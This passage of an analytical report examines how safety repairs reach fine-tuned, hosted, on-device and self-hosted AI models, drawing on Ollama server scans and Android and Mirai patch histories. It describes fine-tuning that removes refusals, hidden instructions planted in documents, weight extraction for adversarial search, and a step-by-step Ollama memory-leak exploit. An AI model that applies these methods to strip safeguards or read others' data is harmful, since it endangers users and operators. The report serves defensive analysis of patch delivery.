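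Li and colleagues designed TRACE for companies that fine-tune and host models for their customers. The company prepares one patch in advance for each original model. It trains a copy of the original for one step on a mixture of harmful and ordinary examples, as a careless or malicious customer might. Then it holds that copy fixed and trains the patch for one step to restore refusals without making the model worse at ordinary tasks. The company repeats these two steps so that the patch works on increasingly damaged copies. When a real customer's model is ready, the company adds the patch unchanged.

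With the patch, models that customers had trained on harmful or mixed data gave safe answers to at least 94% of the harmful test questions. Accuracy on summaries, database queries and school mathematics stayed within 1.7 points of the unpatched models. When the simulated customer trained on harmful data for 30 rounds instead of five, models patched with TRACE still gave safe answers at least 98.7% of the time.

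Li and colleagues also measured how simple merging can harm a model's performance on its own task. They applied RESTA at the same strength to a malicious customer's model and a harmless customer's model. At the strongest setting, safe answers from the malicious customer's model rose from 10.5% to 74.4%, but the harmless customer's model fell from 50.4% to 6.3% on its own task. The insurer could face the same trade-off between safety and task performance if it merged a fix into its claims assistant.

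TRACE's figures look much better than the Safety Direction Adapter's, but the tests differ. Li and colleagues started from models that had lost nearly all their safety, so there was a lot to restore, and they tested the result with plainly harmful questions. Han and Takahashi took derivatives as they found them on Hugging Face and marked them down for refusing harmless requests. Li and colleagues left finer judgements about borderline requests and attacks that adapt to the patch for future work. A model can score 100% on harmful questions by being far too cautious, and good results on three narrow tasks don't rule that out.

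All three methods make a model more cautious in general. None of these experiments involved a fix for a single newly discovered attack, such as the hidden instruction in the insurer's claims. A developer could perhaps package such a fix in the same way, but the developer would have to show that it still works after the derivative's own training.

### Someone has to install the repair

A company that uses TRACE already holds its customers' models, so it can patch all of them without asking anyone. Li and colleagues report that this takes about half a second of extra work per model. Other fine-tuned copies stay unpatched until their makers or operators act.

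The upstream developer can't notify everyone with a fine-tuned copy, because it doesn't know who they are. Chen and colleagues checked 378 models by hand, sampled from the most-downloaded tenth of text-generation models. Of these, 201 named no origin, but 79 of the 201 were derivatives, about a third of all the derivatives in the sample. The records are probably worse for obscure models.

In an average week, people also deleted 127 models that others had built on, which left 528 derivatives untraceable. Han and Takahashi's method and redoing the fine-tuning both start from the aligned original, so a derivative's owner can do neither if the original has been deleted and nobody kept a copy.

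Some makers will know about a repair and decline it. The 14 models that Han and Takahashi tested include one whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals, and people who want such a model have no reason to restore them. Other makers may hesitate with good reason, because the same repair improved some derivatives and made others worse. Han and Takahashi advise anyone with high safety requirements to test a derivative with and without the repair before releasing it. For a small company, this testing may be more work than the original fine-tuning.

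The insurer may have downloaded its claims model from a stranger who fine-tuned it, instead of making one itself. In that case the original's developer doesn't know about the copy, the stranger no longer cares about it, and the insurer, the only one of the three with something to lose, may not know which original model to watch for fixes.

### Fine-tuned models on OpenAI's servers

OpenAI knows about every fine-tuned copy of its models that it hosts, because customers train and run them on its servers. It can put a filter in front of these copies or shut them down. It is now winding down its fine-tuning service. It closed the service to new users in May 2026 and, from 2 July, to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will not be able to start new training jobs, but existing fine-tuned models will keep running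 until OpenAI retires their base model.

OpenAI words this last rule confusingly. It says it will disable fine-tuned models only when the base model "is deprecated", but it defines a model as deprecated from the day it announces the model's retirement, often months before the shutdown. A reply in the OpenAI forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal* explains that the rule means the shutdown itself. There may be exceptions, since a developer who keeps a list of shutdown dates notes in another thread, *With gpt-4o being deprecated*, that OpenAI has let some fine-tuned models run past their base model's official shutdown date.

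A fine-tuned copy at OpenAI therefore usually has an end date, even if the customer has forgotten about the copy. But until then, the customer has fewer ways to repair it than the owner of a downloaded copy. After 6 January the customer can't repeat the fine-tuning on a newer, better-defended model. It also never had the weights, so it can't merge in a fix or attach its own adapter. Only OpenAI can protect the copy, most likely with a filter. When the base model shuts down, the customer has to use a standard model or take its training data elsewhere. If it then fine-tunes an open model, OpenAI can't filter or retire the new copy.

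## Models that run on users' own machines and phones

A fix reaches a model on someone's own machine only if somebody replaces a file there. Depending on how the model was installed, the company that makes the operating system or browser, the maker of an app, or the user may need to do this.

### Models that come with a device or an app

Apple, Google and Microsoft build small language models into their operating systems for jobs such as summarising text, and several apps can share one copy. If someone finds an attack on the model, the company can send out repaired weights, and every app that uses the model gets the fix without any work by the app's developer. These should be the easiest to fix of the models that run outside a host's servers.

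Models on users' own devices are still harder to fix than hosted models. The maker has to deliver the new weights to every device, and devices that are offline, out of storage or out of support keep the old ones. Android phones in particular have a poor record of receiving system updates. A repaired model that needs more memory than the old one may not run on the cheapest devices. The maker may also hear of an attack later than a host would, because requests that never leave the device don't appear in its logs.

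When a developer packs a model into an app, only that developer can replace it. Suppose the insurer adds a small model to its phone app to read photographed receipts. If the upstream developer publishes repaired weights, Apple or Google can't swap them in, because the model is a file inside the insurer's app. The insurer has to notice the repair, redo its own fine-tuning and compression, test the result on slow phones and release a new version of the app. App stores can then install the update automatically. If the insurer has stopped working on the app, its users don't get the repair. Every other developer whose app contains the model has to do the same work separately.

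Some apps download their model when they first start, so the developer can replace the model without releasing a new version of the app. The replacement doesn't have to go through the app store, but the developer still has to make it.

When a model is built into an app, anyone can install the app and try to copy out the weights. An attacker who succeeds can search for adversarial inputs on their own computer without sending the app's provider any requests. An input found this way should work on every phone that still has those weights.

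### Open models on private servers

Nobody can push a fix to a person who has downloaded an open model and runs it on their own computer or server. Many such people use Ollama, a free program that downloads and runs open models. *Silent Brothers*, a study by Censys, a company that scans the internet, and SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, counted the Ollama installations that strangers could reach.

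By default, Ollama accepts requests only from programs on the same machine. Operators can change one setting to use it from elsewhere, but this may open it to the whole internet. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* that Ollama requires no login, so anyone who finds an open server can list its models, use them, and add or copy models.

Over 293 days, SentinelLABS and Censys recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries. About 23,000 hosts (13%) produced nearly 76% of the observations, or roughly 240 each. Another 36% appeared only once. A smaller group of 5,000 hosts was online 87% of the time and ran an average of 1.8 models.

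Other counts vary widely. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) found 12,269 in February 2026, and according to Cornelißen, the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 on 10 November. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), a security company's report on a flaw in Ollama, puts the number at roughly 300,000 without explaining the figure.

Part of the difference comes from counting over months instead of at one time. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), a year-long measurement of open Ollama servers, found that about 775 internet addresses joined the group each day and 761 left. Over a quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day. Home internet connections often change address, so a long count can include the same machine several times. Thousands or tens of thousands of servers are probably open at any one time, not hundreds of thousands.

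These servers run similar models. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the top three model families, in that order, whether SentinelLABS ranked them by observations, hosts or days online. Llama and Qwen2 appeared together on 40,694 hosts. Almost half of all hosts had models in the same 4-bit compressed format, Q4_K_M. SentinelLABS warns that one flaw in how such models handle certain tokens could therefore affect a large share of these servers at once.

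Ollama labels a model's family by its architecture, so "llama" also covers models that other companies trained from scratch on the same design, and "qwen2" covers the later Qwen2.5. The scan probably used these labels, in which case its ranking is better evidence of shared software than of shared weights. A bug in the code that runs the Llama architecture could affect every model labeled "llama", but a jailbreak found on one of them might not work on the others.

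More than 48% of the hosts advertised tool use, meaning that the model can call other software, for example to search files or run code. SentinelLABS considers the combination of tools, weak login controls and open access the most serious risk it found. But the operators of these hosts may not have connected any tools, so the 48% is best read as an upper limit on the share of hosts where a successful prompt injection could lead to actions.

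At least 201 hosts used standard instructions that tell the model to ignore its safety rules. SentinelLABS thinks the true number is higher, because it could see only the instructions that servers revealed. The operators of these hosts have no reason to install a fix that restores refusals.

Telling the other operators about a fix would also be difficult. Between 16% and 19% of the hosts had no clear network owner, depending on how they were classified. By one method, 56% were on fixed-line telecoms networks, which include home internet providers. A cloud company can contact a customer or switch off a server, but SentinelLABS notes that these controls often don't exist for home networks and small hosting companies.

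### What the scans miss

An outside scan can detect only machines that are open to the internet, so it misses most people who install Ollama and keep its default settings. The people it finds have exposed a server that requires no login, and they may well be less careful than average about updates too. If so, a delay measured on open servers would overstate the typical delay for self-hosted models.

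Attacks on a model's behaviour, however, don't need an open server. If the insurer runs its claims assistant on a server behind a firewall, no scan will find it, but a customer can still send in a claim with a hidden instruction. The scans are therefore a poor measure of how many self-hosted models such an attack could reach.

SentinelLABS counted which models were present but did not measure how quickly anyone replaced them. Google released Gemma 2 in 2024 and Gemma 3 in March 2025. The older model's high rank suggests that people keep using what they downloaded, but it could also rank high because new users still choose it.

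*Ollama in the Wild* comes closer to measuring upgrades because it recorded software versions, which anyone can get by querying an open Ollama server. Version 0.1.33, released in 2024, was the most common over the whole year and was still among the three most common in each of the last five months. The study describes upgrading in place as limited. It also found that version numbers persisted in the group for longer than individual addresses did.

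That last finding suggests that the old versions aren't all on a fixed set of forgotten machines. Some addresses disappear and new ones appear, and many of the new ones run old software. Some of these are probably the same machines at new addresses. Others may be new installations from an old script or a saved copy of the program, which people can still use after the developers publish a repaired version.

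The rapid turnover also makes it hard to measure how many days operators take to upgrade, as researchers can when they are able to follow each device. If an address showed version 0.1.33 on Monday and 0.17.1 on Friday, its operator may have upgraded, or the address may have passed to a different operator. However, *Ollama in the Wild* reports that open servers are concentrated at a limited number of hosting providers, so a change by those providers or by Ollama itself could reach many of the servers.

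Strangers already appear to use this access. Rapid7 saw traces of outsiders in the model lists of 4,209 (54.8%) of the 7,675 servers it found in November. According to Cornelißen, 3,091 servers had entries with names such as "zzvitals-beacon", some of which included the server's own address, and 1,817 had models loaded from a bare internet address. Some traces may come from researchers or automated surveys. Still, outsiders can evidently add models to thousands of these servers, while the companies that trained the original models have no legitimate way to update them.

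### A memory flaw in Ollama

In 2026 a serious bug in Ollama showed how slowly news of a fix can reach the people who have to install it. Cyera found that an attacker could read the memory of an open Ollama server, including other users' conversations, with three requests and no password.

The attack uses GGUF, a common file format for model weights. A GGUF file begins with a description of its contents, including how many numbers each block of weights contains.

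1. The attacker uploads a small GGUF file whose description claims that it contains far more numbers than it does. In Cyera's demonstration, it claimed a million.
2. The attacker asks Ollama to convert the file to a different number format. Ollama believes the description and keeps reading past the end of the file's data into whatever else is in its memory. It writes all of this into a new model file.
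3. The attacker tells Ollama to upload the new model to a server. Ollama accepts a web address as part of a model's name, so the attacker can choose a name that sends the file to their own machine.

Most conversions would garble the stolen text, so Cyera converted 16-bit numbers into 32-bit ones, which loses nothing. The memory could contain conversations, the hidden instructions that operators give their models, and the passwords that programs use to reach other services. If the insurer's assistant ran on such a server, an attacker could read customers' claims as the model processed them.

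The repair is simple and fixes this bug completely. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), Ollama now checks that the declared size doesn't exceed the file's actual length before it reads anything. CVE-2026-7482 is the flaw's number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities that MITRE, a US non-profit, helps to run. The record rates the flaw 9.1 out of 10 for severity and lists every version before 0.17.1 as affected, including 0.1.33, the most common version in *Ollama in the Wild*.

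Cyera reported the flaw to Ollama on 2 February. Ollama replied on 25 February with a proposed fix, and Cyera confirmed that it worked. Ollama then asked Cyera to apply for a CVE number itself, and Cyera applied through MITRE on 2 March. MITRE had not resolved the request by 26 April, so Cyera went to Echo, another organisation that can issue the numbers. The records agree on the order of events but differ by a few days on some dates.

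| Event in 2026 | Cyera's timeline | Other records |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama has a fix | 25 February | MITRE gives 25 February as the date the flaw became public |
| Echo assigns the CVE number | 28 April | MITRE says 30 April |
| The CVE record appears | 1 May | MITRE says 4 May |

NVD's *CVE-2026-7482 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, also gives 4 May. Cyera's timeline has an entry for 29 February, a date that didn't exist in 2026, so it is safer to rely on the official records where the two differ. NewMaxx (2026), in *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE*, a bulletin for people who run Ollama, says that version 0.17.1 was released with the fix on 25 February. On these dates, the public warning came 68 days after the fix.

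During that time operators had little reason to hurry to update. Ollama's release notes for 0.17.1, reproduced in Repo One's *Update dependency ollama/ollama to v0.24.0*, list six changes, including support for a new family of models, better use of memory and a setting that turns off automatic update downloads, but don't mention a security problem. NewMaxx reports that Echo also criticized this omission. Cyera had warned Ollama on 26 February that users wouldn't know the update was urgent unless the release said so.

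Even if it had been clearly labeled, operators would have had to read a lot to find it. Between version 0.12.11 in November 2025 and version 0.24.0 in May 2026, Ollama published more than 50 releases, about two a week. Most added models or fixed small annoyances. Someone with a working server could reasonably skip such releases, given the information available.

By keeping quiet, Ollama hid the flaw from operators better than from attackers who studied its code. Ollama develops its program in public, and the title of the change that fixed the flaw includes the words "tensor size is valid". A tensor is a block of weights, so a skilled reader could have worked backwards from the change to the bug.

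The CVE number had a practical effect as soon as it appeared in the published lists that update tools rely on. GitHub, which hosts the code for Ollama and many other projects, reviewed its own entry on 8 May, according to the GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-x8qc-fggm-mpqg* (2026). On the same day a bot called Renovate opened a request on GitHub (2026) for one project to move from Ollama 0.3.6 to 0.17.1, and labelled it a security update. That project uses Ollama's code as a component and may never have run an open server, but many developers rely on such tools to learn when to update.

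The people who package Ollama for others also add to the delay. A request on Repo One, a US military site for software packages, would update Ollama directly from 0.12.11 to 0.24.0. Until someone accepted it, the package still specified a version from before the fix, so even people who installed the newest package there would have received the flaw.

It is unclear whether criminals used the flaw in the meantime. On 4 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment to the CVE record that lists no known exploitation, and NewMaxx notes that Cyera didn't publish working attack code. But the attack leaves no error in the server's logs, so operators might not have noticed it. NewMaxx advises anyone whose old server was open to the internet to assume that its secrets leaked and replace them, since upgrading only prevents further leaks.

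A second researcher, Jeremy Brown, used AI to help find a similar memory flaw in the same part of Ollama. The coordination centre CERT/CC published it on 22 April under a different number, before Cyera's flaw appeared in the catalogue. NewMaxx could not establish whether version 0.17.1 also fixes the flaw Brown found, and Ollama gave operators no clear answer on whether they were safe from both.

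### Automatic updates can fail too

Automatic updates can help users who don't read release notes, but not every installation has them. Ollama's desktop app for Windows checks for new versions in the background by default. On a Linux server, or in a container (a sealed package that holds a program and everything it needs), the operator usually has to install new versions or write a script to do it. A server that several people share is more likely to run in one of these two ways than on someone's desktop.

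Ollama's Windows updater also had a serious flaw. Researchers at the security company Striga found that its check on whether a downloaded update is genuine did nothing (Help Net Security, *Unpatched flaws turn Ollama's auto-updater into a persistent RCE vector, researchers say*, 2026). A second bug let whoever controlled the update server's response place a program in the folder whose contents Windows runs at every login. This attack is much harder than Cyera's, because the attacker would first have to take over Ollama's update server, intercept the connection or change settings on the victim's computer.

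Striga reported the problem in late January, received one acknowledgement from a maintainer, and then heard nothing more. Poland's computer emergency team, CERT Polska, published a warning on 29 April. By 10 May NewMaxx could find no published fix, and recommended in its bulletin that Windows users turn off automatic downloads. NewMaxx also advised them to install version 0.17.1 or later at once. Users who did both would have closed the memory flaw but would have to install the next fix by hand.

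The release notes for version 0.23.3 include a line about hardening the app's "update flows". This line may refer to Striga's findings, but the notes don't name them, so an operator who had switched off updates couldn't tell from the notes whether it was safe to switch them back on.

Smaller faults also stopped some users from receiving updates. According to the release notes for 0.17.4, the app can't update itself from 0.17.1, so users of that version must download Ollama again. Version 0.17.1 contained the memory fix, so people who installed that fix promptly then stopped receiving later versions. Until 0.18.0, the app's "Reset to Defaults" button also switched off automatic downloads, and users who pressed it had no obvious reason to suspect this.

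### Updating the program and updating the model

Upgrading Ollama usually leaves downloaded models unchanged, because Ollama fetches a model again only when the user asks for it. For example, some Qwen 3.5 models kept repeating themselves because a setting was missing, and Ollama told users in the notes for version 0.17.5 that they might have to download the models again as well as install the new version.

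A new version of the program can still change how an old model behaves. Ollama contains code that arranges a conversation into the format each model expects and interprets the model's requests to use tools. Version 0.20.6 changed this code to improve tool use in Google's Gemma 4, and 0.22.1 changed how Ollama prepares prompts for that model. Such changes can fix faults in how Ollama handles a model's input or output, but they don't teach the model to ignore a hidden instruction in a document, because that depends mainly on its weights.

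The memory flaw and the hidden instruction in the insurer's claims therefore need different updates. Installing 0.17.1 closes the memory flaw for every model on the server, while downloading repaired weights could help protect the assistant against the hidden instruction.

Downloading a model again helps only if its developer has repaired it under the same name. Developers more often put improvements into the next generation. A user who downloads Gemma 2 again does not get the safety training Google gave Gemma 3. Switching to the newer model requires the same testing as changing a hosted model, and a computer with enough memory to run it. No shutdown date forces users to switch.

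Ollama's app can display a message that a model is out of date, though until version 0.19.0 it sometimes did so wrongly. An operator who runs Ollama on a server and never opens the app won't see the message. Ollama also offers hosted models, which users select by adding ":cloud" to a name. Two Ollama users may therefore depend on different parties for the same fix, and one of them may be solely responsible for getting it.

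## What slow updates did on Android phones and connected devices

Android phones had the problem of late fixes long before AI models did, and researchers have much better data on the phones. They can't follow one Ollama server for long because its internet address changes, but they can follow a phone whose owner installs an app that records its Android version each day.

### The path of an Android fix

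Android is an operating system that Google develops and hundreds of companies adapt for their own phones. A flaw may be in Google's code, in a chip maker's driver (the software that operates a piece of hardware) or in the Linux kernel, the open-source core of Android. A fix for a flaw in the kernel can pass through five parties:

1. Linux's developers publish the repaired code.
2. Google adds it to Android and announces it in a security bulletin. If the flaw is in a driver, the chip maker supplies the repair.
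3. The phone maker combines this code with its own changes and tests the result, separately for each model of phone.
4. The mobile network may ask for further changes and run its own tests.
5. The user installs the update.

*Security Metrics for the Android Ecosystem* (Thomas, Beresford and Rice, 2015) compared release dates and found that a new Linux version took 137 days on average to appear in a version of Android. A new version of OpenSSL, which encrypts internet connections, took 120. *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019) found that Qualcomm, which makes chips, and the Linux developers released their own fixes for security flaws well before Android's security team did. Anyone could study the repaired Linux code while phones still ran the old code.

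Phone makers add to the work of preparing updates by making their own changes to Android, according to *Data Security on Mobile Devices* (2021). Samsung, for example, builds in its Bixby assistant. Between July 2011 and July 2015, Thomas and his co-authors counted 28 Android versions from Google, but their volunteers' phones ran 1,270 different builds. The phones came from 301 makers and used 1,460 mobile networks.

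Makers also have little to gain from updating phones. Thomas and colleagues compare phones to used cars, because the maker knows whether a phone will get updates and the buyer doesn't. Buyers won't pay more for a well-supported phone if they can't tell it from a neglected one.

### How many phones were exposed

Thomas and colleagues used data from 20,400 phones and tablets whose owners had installed a research app called Device Analyzer. Most took part only briefly, but 2,110 contributed for more than six months. The researchers chose 11 critical flaws that affected Android regardless of the phone's manufacturer, and checked each day which of them could still affect each device.

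A device counted as insecure if it ran a vulnerable version and had received no update that might have fixed the flaw. It counted as secure if it ran a version known to be safe. Some makers add a fix to an old version without changing its number, so devices that might have received such a fix counted as "maybe secure". With that group left out, an average of 87.7% of devices were insecure over the four years.

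Counting some of the "maybe secure" devices as safe would lower that figure. But the study ignored flaws that individual makers had added, and its volunteers had newer versions of Android than the average user. Correcting for either would raise it. The figure measures exposure, and most exposed phones may never have been attacked.

To compare makers, the researchers gave each a score out of ten:

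score = 4f + 3u + 3 × 2/(1 + eᵐ)

Here f is the share of devices free of the known critical flaws, u is the share running the newest version their maker had shipped, and m is the average number of known flaws the maker hadn't fixed on any of its devices. For Android as a whole, f was 0.123, u was 0.052 and m was 0.53, which gives 0.49 + 0.16 + 2.22 = 2.87.

More than three-quarters of this score comes from m, which counts a flaw as fixed once one device has the fix. On an average day, about half a flaw had no fix on any device, yet seven in eight devices were exposed, so most of the delay came after a fix existed.

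The phone's maker mattered a lot. Google's Nexus devices, which got updates directly from Google, scored 5.17, against 2.70 for all others. The Galaxy Nexus and one version of HTC's Desire HD started on the same build of Android. The researchers saw 49 different versions on the Galaxy Nexus, while the HTC phone received a single update, in early 2012.

Thomas and colleagues also found that phone makers were the main cause of the delay, because they were slow to offer updates or never offered them. Users usually installed an update fairly soon after they were offered one. Once a new version had appeared on one phone of a given model, half of all phones of that model had it within 30 days, and 95% within 324 days. Across all Android devices, a new version took 350 days to reach half and 1,100 days to reach 95%.

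Some fixes also spread slowly because app developers have to change their apps. Android apps use a component called WebView to display web pages, and a flaw in it let an attacker who tampered with a phone's web traffic run code inside an app. Google fixed the flaw in late 2012, but the fix stopped some older apps from working until their developers updated them. Two and a half years later, 25.7% of the devices that connected to Google's app store were still vulnerable.

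In January 2015 Google confirmed that it would no longer write fixes for WebView on Android 4.3 and earlier, although version 4.3 was only 18 months old. Old copies of WebView kept working, so users got no warning that the fixes had stopped. A retired OpenAI model, by contrast, stops working.

### What Google changed

Google introduced Project Treble with Android 8.0 in 2017 to speed up updates. It separated the main Android system from the software specific to each device, so that makers can update the system without rewriting the device software. According to *Data Security on Mobile Devices*, more phones got updates afterward, especially in the United States, but entry-level and mid-range phones still rarely received any.

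In May 2019, 42.1% of Android users worldwide still had a version from 2014 or earlier, which left about a billion devices without security updates. The figure shows that Google couldn't easily repair the update system on phones people already owned. It is weak evidence of how well Treble works, because those versions predate Treble.

A second project, Mainline, lets Google update some parts of Android 10 and later through its app store, without going through the phone maker or mobile carrier. A phone can therefore have two security dates, one for these parts and one for the rest. The Android Open Source Project's *Android Security Bulletin—July 2025* (2025) explains that a maker can use either of two patch levels for the same month, and only the later one guarantees all of that month's fixes. Kernel and driver updates still depend mostly on the maker.

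Some makers now promise to support their phones for longer. Google promised seven years of updates for its Pixel 8 in 2023, and Samsung did the same for its Galaxy S24 in 2024. These promises make it less likely that a phone will be left without updates, but they don't cover how quickly each fix will arrive.

Fixes can take months to reach even Google's own phones. *Aftershock* (2026) measured how long fixes for Linux kernel flaws took to reach Pixel phones after the Linux developers had published them. The sample has only eight cases, each pairing one flaw with one device that received the fix. All eight fixes took more than 60 days, seven more than 90, and four more than 180. These figures exclude cases where the device still had no fix, so the typical wait is longer. Google added the fixes to its shared version of the kernel fairly quickly, and most of the delay came between that step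 and their arrival on the phones.

*An Empirical Study of Android Security Bulletins in Different Vendors* (2020) compared bulletins from Google, Samsung, LG and Huawei, which covered 3,171 flaws. Delay was unlikely when the fix was in Android's own public code, but makers differed in how they handled flaws in Qualcomm's chips and other outside components. A bulletin only shows when a maker announced a fix, and the fix may reach a cheap phone much later or not at all.

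### A longer embargo for phone makers

Google used to publish details of Android flaws every month. According to PhoneArena, phone makers and chip makers got a private copy of each bulletin 30 days earlier so that they could test fixes before attackers learned about the flaws. Google changed this schedule in 2025. That year's July bulletin was the first of 120 to list no flaws, and the September bulletin listed 119 (Android Authority, 2025).

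Google's monthly Android bulletins now contain only high-risk fixes, mainly for flaws that attackers already use. Google holds the rest for larger releases in March, June, September and December, according to Red Hot Cyber's *Google changes Android strategy* (2025). This is meant to help phone makers fix the most dangerous flaws first. It also suits makers that would never have managed twelve updates a year. Many cheaper phones get updates only every three or six months, according to PhoneArena.

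The drawback is a longer embargo, since phone makers now get several months' notice of the quarterly fixes. Android Authority reports a warning from the developers of GrapheneOS, a version of Android built for privacy and security, that tens of thousands of engineers at dozens of companies can see the private bulletin, so its details could reach attackers well before most phones have the fixes. A leak would be worse than publication in one respect, because attackers would know about the flaws without phone owners knowing.

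The embargo also delays developers who are ready to patch. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported in September that GrapheneOS could already ship the fixes due in December, but only if it withheld the source code. Users who cared most about security could have had the fixes three months earlier, though they would have had to run code that outsiders couldn't inspect.

When the embargo ends, attackers get the details quickly. In its November 2025 bulletin, the Android Open Source Project (2025) promised to release the repaired source code within 48 hours. Anyone can then compare it with the old code to find the flaw. A phone that gets the update in March is exposed until then to anyone who made that comparison in November. Google's longer embargo gives makers more time to prepare an update, but it can't help phones whose makers never prepare one.

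### Mirai and default passwords

Phone owners at least know who made their phones, but many cheap cameras and routers have had no support from a known maker. In 2016, criminals used a program called Mirai to hijack hundreds of thousands of these devices. They formed a botnet, a network of hijacked devices controlled by one operator, and used it to attack websites.

Mirai contacted random internet addresses, looking for devices that accepted remote logins through Telnet, an old protocol for controlling a computer over a network. When it found one, it tried ten username and password pairs from a list of 62, most of them factory settings such as "admin" or "123456". If a login worked, Mirai reported the device to a server, and another program logged in and installed Mirai there. The infected device then began searching for others.

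Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, measured the botnet's growth with a network telescope, a set of 4.7 million internet addresses with almost no legitimate traffic. They could identify Mirai's search messages because a normally random number in each one always matched the destination address, which would happen by chance about once in four billion messages. The researchers counted the devices searching at the start of each hour.

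Mirai took over 834 devices in its first minute on 1 August 2016 and about 64,500 in 20 hours. It levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 in September, peaked at 600,000 in late November and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017. The telescope received messages from 55.4 million different addresses over the whole period. As with the Ollama servers, counting addresses over months greatly overstates the number of devices.

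Most of the devices the researchers could identify were cameras, video recorders and home routers. Each was weak, but together they sent 623 gigabits of data per second at the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs. An attack on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix and Twitter.

This record provides little evidence about the effect of publishing a flaw, because criminals already knew that many devices had default passwords, and an earlier botnet, BASHLITE, had used the same method. Keeping Mirai's password list secret would have protected hardly anyone. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but Mirai could infect it again using the same password. Owners usually didn't know they had a problem, and the devices had no screen to show a warning.

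Publication did matter in the case of Mirai, whose author released its source code on 30 September 2016. Other criminals soon ran their own versions, and Antonakakis and colleagues eventually found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure. As Shevlane and Dafoe would predict, the working code helped people who could run a botnet but might not have built one. But it came from a criminal who was already using it, so no researcher could have withheld it.

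Some network operators may have acted against Mirai when device makers didn't. Telefónica Colombia had more infections than any other network in September, and by February the number had fallen by 98.5%. The researchers take such steep falls in a few networks as a sign that the operators acted, but they didn't observe what the operators did.

### Attacks after an exploit was published

Mirai's peak in November 2016 is more closely connected to publication. On 7 November, someone using the name kenzo2017 published a way to run commands on the D1000 modem, which Zyxel made for the Irish internet provider Eir. Providers can manage customers' modems remotely through a numbered network channel, port 7547, and the D1000 accepted commands from strangers there. In *TR-069 NewNTPServer Exploits*, Ullrich (2016) notes that the post included working code and didn't mention any warning to Eir.

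On 22 November, The Register's *Irish eyes are crying* (2016) reported that tens of thousands of Eir's customers had modems that appeared vulnerable. According to Rapid7 (2016), attacks were under way by 26 November, 19 days after the post. Austria's computer emergency team, CERT.at (2016), concluded that somebody had apparently built the published code into a version of Mirai, which until then had spread only by guessing passwords.

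The next day, many Deutsche Telekom customers in Germany lost their connections. Flashpoint (2016) put the number affected at over 900,000, but their routers may not all have been infected. The routers came from a different manufacturer, and a security company that tested one found that the exploit didn't work but that the router froze under moderate traffic. Deutsche Telekom said an error in the attackers' code had crashed the devices. The outage therefore shows how much damage the search for victims did, but it is poor evidence of how many routers the attackers controlled.

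Early estimates of the infections were also too high. Ullrich guessed the flaw might have added one to two million devices to Mirai, but the network telescope never recorded more than 600,000 active at once. That was still at least double the September level.

The timing and the shared code make it likely that publication caused this rise. Attackers might have found the flaw anyway, since researchers had reported other faults in the same remote-management systems in earlier years. But publication spared them that work, and they launched a worldwide attack less than three weeks after the example became public.

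What happened next depended on the internet providers. Deutsche Telekom sent new software to its customers' routers within days. Antonakakis and colleagues found that European networks such as Eircom (now Eir) and TalkTalk quickly became some of the most infected but had dropped back by 10 December, which they attribute to prompt patching. The fix was late because the researcher apparently gave nobody time to prepare one, but it spread quickly once it existed. This case therefore supports warning the maker first. It is weaker evidence about publishing flaws whose fixes already exist but spread slowly.

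### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

Governments have begun to make manufacturers responsible for updates. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network, such as routers, cameras and phone apps. It entered into force in December 2024, but its obligations take effect in stages.

NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms that manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively using since 11 September 2026. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they must send an early warning to their national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours of learning of the attack, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. They must also inform affected users. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover,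 whichever is greater.

The reporting rule covers products that a company no longer supports, but it doesn't require the company to repair them. According to Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026), the duty to provide security updates starts in December 2027 and lasts for the product's support period. Sorena, a compliance website, says that period must be at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time. *In Case of Incident*, a guide from the chip maker Microchip, adds that the updates must be free and prompt.

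Products sold before 11 December 2027 are generally exempt from the update duty unless the manufacturer substantially changes them afterwards, so a camera sold in 2026 may never be covered. Like Treble, the remedy mostly benefits people who buy new devices.

The Act does not single out AI models, so whether it covers a model depends on how the company supplies it. According to Addleshaw Goddard's account of the European Commission's July 2026 guidance, the Act covers software that users obtain and run on their own systems. It covers software that users only reach over the internet if that software supports the functions of a covered product.

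By that test, a model built into a phone app or household appliance should be covered as part of the product, but a chatbot used only through a browser should not. If the insurer's app depended on a remote model that the insurer had built and hosted itself, that model would probably be covered too. The answer is less clear if the app calls a model from OpenAI, because under the guidance, coverage depends on whether the manufacturer designed the remote service or was responsible for its design.

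If the insurer fine-tunes an open model and puts it in its own app, the insurer is the manufacturer of the whole app. From December 2027 it would have to deal with the app's security flaws and report flaws in a component to whoever maintains it. That could give developers of open models a source of reports they now lack. The reporting duty doesn't apply if the component has no maintainer, and many fine-tuned models on Hugging Face probably have none. A company that downloads a model and runs it only for its own staff isn't selling a product, so it probably wouldn't have these duties.

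Some attacks on AI models may also fall outside the Act's definition of an actively exploited flaw, which involves a malicious actor exploiting the product without authorisation. An instruction hidden in a customer's document fits this definition fairly well, but a phone owner jailbreaking the model on their own phone fits it poorly. A manufacturer could therefore have to report some attacks and not others, even if the same new weights would reduce both kinds.

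### How well the comparison with AI models holds

Android's problem began when hundreds of companies changed a shared system, and fine-tuned models have the same problem on a larger scale. Google could send its bulletin to every phone maker it worked with, but the developer of an open model doesn't know who has copied it. Adapters are roughly equivalent to Treble, though an adapter depends more closely on the original model it was trained with. Hosted models are much more like Nexus phones, because one company often writes the fix and runs the machines that need it.

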